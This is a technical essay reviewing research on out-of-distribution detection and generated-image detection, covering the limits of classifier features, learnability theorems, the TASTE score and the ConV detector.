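The last row matters because ordinary errors can outnumber OOD inputs. If 10 of 1,000 inputs are OOD and the classifier mislabels 5% of the rest, a perfect OOD detector catches the 10 but leaves about 50 wrong labels. Standard benchmarks penalise a detector for flagging those 50, because they are ID inputs. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) therefore scores detectors separately on correctly and wrongly classified ID inputs. Across its 56 models, OOD detection improved as classification accuracy rose, then got worse as accuracy rose further.

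A single score also doesn't distinguish between kinds of shift. Jaziri and colleagues found that several detectors separated CIFAR-10 from other data well, but gave overlapping scores to very different OOD sets. This matters if we should discard a corrupted image but retrain the model when a new class appears.

### The case against classifier features

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that a classifier trained only on ID classes often lacks the information needed to recognise OOD inputs. A network can learn to separate cars from trucks without learning what distinguishes either from a dog, so its features for a dog may resemble those for a truck even though the images look very different.

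In one experiment, a network trained on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) classified 95% of test images correctly. When the OOD class was dogs, their features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', and Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, close to chance.

To test larger networks, they trained a linear classifier to separate ID from OOD features using labelled examples of both. They treat the classifier's remaining error as irreducible because an ordinary detector has no such examples. On ImageNet-OOD, a set of classes chosen not to overlap with ImageNet-1K's, this error was still above 5% for the largest network they tried, a version of DINOv2.

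"Irreducible" is too strong, because a curved boundary can separate features that a linear one cannot. If ID features lay on a circle and OOD features at its centre, a linear score would do no better than chance, but distance from the circle would separate them perfectly. The near-total overlap of cats and dogs is more convincing evidence that features can lack the necessary information.

Even when the features contain a signal, a detector may not use the directions that carry it. Li and colleagues ran PCA on ID and OOD features together and kept whichever number of leading components gave Mahalanobis distance the highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average over four ImageNet networks. But on one vision transformer, the components that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist. Relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM, which choose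 directions using only ID data, gave the transformers little or no improvement over plain Mahalanobis distance on ImageNet-OOD.

Confidence scores have a different problem, because a classifier can be unsure about ID inputs and confident about OOD ones. It has good reason to be unsure about ImageNet photographs that show objects from several classes, just as it does with similar breeds of dog. When Li and colleagues used only these photographs as ID inputs, the AUROC against ImageNet-OOD was only about 60%. Networks were also confidently wrong about pictures of striped textures, and confidence scores did about as well as chance at detecting them.

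One of their language experiments shows why a missed OOD input is not always a problem. It tested a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another on sentence pairs based on image captions. Confidence scores classified about 95% of these pairs as ID. But the caption dataset uses the same three labels as the training data, so the model may have judged many of the pairs correctly. If so, its confidence was a reasonable sign that its answers were right, even though it was a poor way to detect the new distribution.

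Training a network to detect shifts can also make it worse at handling them. Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to be unsure about a set of auxiliary outliers. Detection improved on most of the new-class test sets, but accuracy on covariate-shifted images of known classes fell by more than 10%.

### How far this reaches tangent residuals

Part of Li and colleagues' argument applies to any score computed from features, including local tangent residuals, which they did not test. As with networks trained on a single domain, if dogs and cats have the same distribution of features, they also have the same distribution of tangent residuals, no matter how accurately the detector estimates the surface.

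The argument about irrelevant directions applies here too. In Li and colleagues' PCA, as in Ren and colleagues' near-OOD test, the leading directions were the useful ones, and a tangent residual discards the leading directions of the ID features. These two sets of leading directions may differ, because Li and colleagues included OOD features in their PCA and a local tangent space can differ from a global one. Still, their result gives little reason to expect residuals to work well on new ImageNet classes.

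Features learned without class labels avoid the first problem but can lack the information that distinguishes ID from OOD inputs. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) proves that detection must fail if the learning objective is independent of the labels that define the ID set and the network keeps only the information needed for that objective. Suppose the ID set is circles of any colour and a network learns to represent only colour. A red square then gets the same features as a red circle, so its tangent residual is just as small. The theorem describes an extreme case, since real features are rarely completely independent of the labels.

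### No guarantee without an assumption about OOD inputs

Even with better features, detection would still depend on where OOD inputs fall. Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which ID and OOD inputs follow normal distributions with means 0 and 2, and both standard deviations are 1. Flagging inputs with low ID density, which are those far from 0 on either side, gives an AUROC of 85.5%. Using the input itself as the score raises the AUROC to 92.1%, although it is a terrible model of the ID data. If the OOD mean were −2 instead, the same score would have an AUROC of 7.9%. The ID data are identical in both cases, so they cannot determine which score to use.

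*GradPCA* generalises this with a theorem that, for any detector and any ID distribution, there is some OOD distribution on which the detector does no better than guessing. One such distribution consists of OOD inputs that the detector flags no more often than it flags ID inputs. The paper then redefines ID inputs as those the model can classify correctly, which brings detection closer to predicting whether the model will err.

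Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, call OOD detection learnable if some algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the best result its type of model allows as the ID training set grows. The same algorithm must work for every pair of ID and OOD distributions under consideration. They prove that no algorithm can do this if every pair is allowed. When the two distributions overlap, the right decision in the overlap depends on how common OOD inputs are there, and ID data contain no information about that.

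Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that detection can be unlearnable even when ID and OOD inputs don't overlap and the algorithm may use as many samples as each case needs. Suppose ID inputs are spread over the interval from 0 to 1 except for one unknown point, and every OOD input is exactly that point. A finite sample is never enough to identify the missing point. A detector that accepts the gaps between training values may accept every OOD input, and one that accepts only the training values rejects nearly every new ID input. If half of all inputs are OOD, no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below 25% for every non-overlapping pair of ID and OOD distributions.

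Detection becomes learnable if OOD inputs are more than some known distance τ from anywhere ID inputs can occur. A nearest-neighbour detector with a fixed threshold can then accept an input if it lies within τ of a training point. It never accepts an OOD input, and its false alarms disappear as the training set grows. However, covering a 30-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 takes at least 49 trillion balls of radius 0.5, so eliminating false alarms can require far more data than anyone has.

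Garov and Chaudhuri also obtain guarantees without a fixed gap, if the distributions don't overlap and one of the two densities cannot change too abruptly. If this assumption is made about the OOD density, the guarantee is for an algorithm that uses distance from the training points. If it is made about the ID density, the guarantee is for an algorithm that estimates that density and accepts the regions where it is high.

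That OOD inputs lie off the surface is an assumption of the same kind. On its own, it implies only that ID and OOD inputs don't overlap, so an OOD input could still be arbitrarily close to the surface. A threshold on the tangent residual requires the stronger assumption that OOD inputs are at least some minimum distance from the surface.

The benefit of assuming a smooth surface is that a detector can fill in the space between training points. Covering a circle of radius 1 with balls of radius 0.01 takes at least 314 training points, but the earlier example needed only eight quadratic patches with a threshold of 0.01. Filling in the space is justified only if ID inputs occur all along the surface.

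Fang and colleagues conclude that we shouldn't expect one detector to work everywhere, and that different situations need different algorithms. But they also find that detection is learnable for images that clearly differ from the training data in both class and style. This may be why far-OOD benchmarks look so much easier than you would expect from the impossibility theorems.

### Counting only the shifts the model is sensitive to

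Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, propose a score that depends on both the training distribution and the model. For a model output f, such as the probability of the predicted class, the score is

r(x) = Δf(x) + ∇log p(x)·∇f(x),

minus its average over training data. Here p is the density of the training data, ∇f is the direction in which the output changes fastest, and Δf is the sum of the output's second derivatives. A diffusion model supplies an estimate of ∇log p. With an exact ∇log p, the average of r over a shifted distribution q is

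−E_q[∇f(x)·∇log(q(x)/p(x))].

The second factor describes how the distribution has shifted. A shift perpendicular to ∇f contributes nothing, however large it is.

For example, suppose the training inputs follow a standard normal distribution in the plane and the model computes x₂ − x₁. Moving the whole distribution by 10 along the direction (1, 1) leaves the output unchanged, and the average score stays at 0. Moving it by 10 along (1, −1) raises the average score to 14.1. The log-density falls by 50 on average in both cases, so a density detector can't distinguish the two shifts. Kozyra and Reinert trained a small network on this task, and both its prediction error and the TASTE score peaked when the shift was along (1, −1).

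TASTE can rule out some shifts as harmless to the model, but a high score doesn't show that the model is wrong, because a model can be sensitive to a shift and still be correct. For example, if the correct answer is x₂ − x₁ and the model computes it exactly, it makes no errors after either shift, but the average score after the second is still 14.1.

In the clearest result on images, sliding handwritten digits sideways barely changed accuracy or the TASTE score, while rotating them lowered accuracy and raised the score. Likelihood-based scores did not distinguish the two cases.

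TASTE's results on standard benchmarks are mixed. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, it had the highest overall AUROC of ten detectors, at 63.0%, followed by ViM at 60.8%. But on unfamiliar datasets such as SVHN and Textures, it reached 76.5%, compared with 85.2% for energy. On ImageNet, a modified version that combines the responses of many classes reached 84.9% on unfamiliar datasets, compared with 94.3% for ViM. This weakness matters because any label the classifier gives an input from a new class is wrong.

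TASTE's 61.9% on corrupted CIFAR-10 images is harder to interpret. In this benchmark, a detector is supposed to flag every corrupted image, including those the classifier still labels correctly, so it scores lower if it ignores harmless corruption. A more direct test would compare the detector's scores on images the classifier labels correctly with its scores on those it labels wrongly. Kozyra and Reinert also warn that their guarantees apply to averages over a distribution and do not ensure reliable decisions about single inputs.

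### When leaving the surface is what matters

For detecting generated images, the classifier's errors are irrelevant. Even if a generated picture of a dog gets the right label, the user still wants to know that it was generated. *Detecting Generated Images by Fitting Natural Image Distributions* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector, ConV, based on the assumption that natural photographs lie on a surface and generated images lie slightly off it.

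1. Compute the image's features with DINOv2.
2. Flip the image, change its colours slightly or blur it, and compute the features again.
3. Measure how similar the two sets of features are, and average over 20 random alterations.
4. Flag the image as generated if the similarity is low.

DINOv2 learned to ignore these alterations during its training on natural images. They are supposed to move a natural image along the surface, where its features should hardly change. The network has had no such training off the surface, so features there may change more. Like Simard and colleagues' tangent distance, ConV relies on known transformations and never estimates a tangent space from data.

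The theory behind ConV requires that the derivative of the alteration cancel any offset perpendicular to the surface. Flipping an image, one of the alterations ConV uses, doesn't meet this requirement, because it only rearranges the pixels and so cannot cancel any offset. The method doesn't depend on the flip, since leaving it out lowered the average AUROC only from 87.1% to 86.6%. Still, the results are stronger evidence that the method works than that the theory explains why.

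That 87.1% is an average over nine image generators, with ImageNet photographs as the natural images. AEROBLADE, another detector that needs no training on generated images, averaged 57.9%. ConV did best on older generators such as BigGAN (92.8%) and worse on the diffusion transformer DiT (75.3%), where AEROBLADE reached 85.9%. On frames from OpenAI's video generator Sora, ConV reached 87.7%. Changing the alteration to random rotations of up to 45°, which were not part of DINOv2's training, lowered ConV's average to 77.4%.

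Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that generated images move closer to the natural surface as generators improve. They show highly realistic examples whose features barely change under the alterations, so ConV classifies them as natural. They train a flow-based model on natural and generated features to widen the gap between the two, which raises the average to 93.8%. This version, F-ConV, needs generated images for training, while the original does not. Sora dates from 2024, so the results may overstate how well either version works on current images. Zhang and colleagues also did not test a generator trained to evade the detector. If a generator reproduced the distribution of natural photographs exactly, no detector could tell its images from real ones.

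### Errors on the surface

A model can also be wrong about inputs that lie exactly on the data manifold. Suppose the data lie on a circle, the true boundary between two classes is at angle 0, and the classifier places it at 0.1 radians. The classifier labels a point at 0.15 correctly. If an adversary moves the point along the circle to 0.05, the predicted label changes but the true class does not. The point's distance from the circle is still zero, so no test for off-manifold inputs can detect the error, even with perfect estimates of the tangent spaces and curvature.
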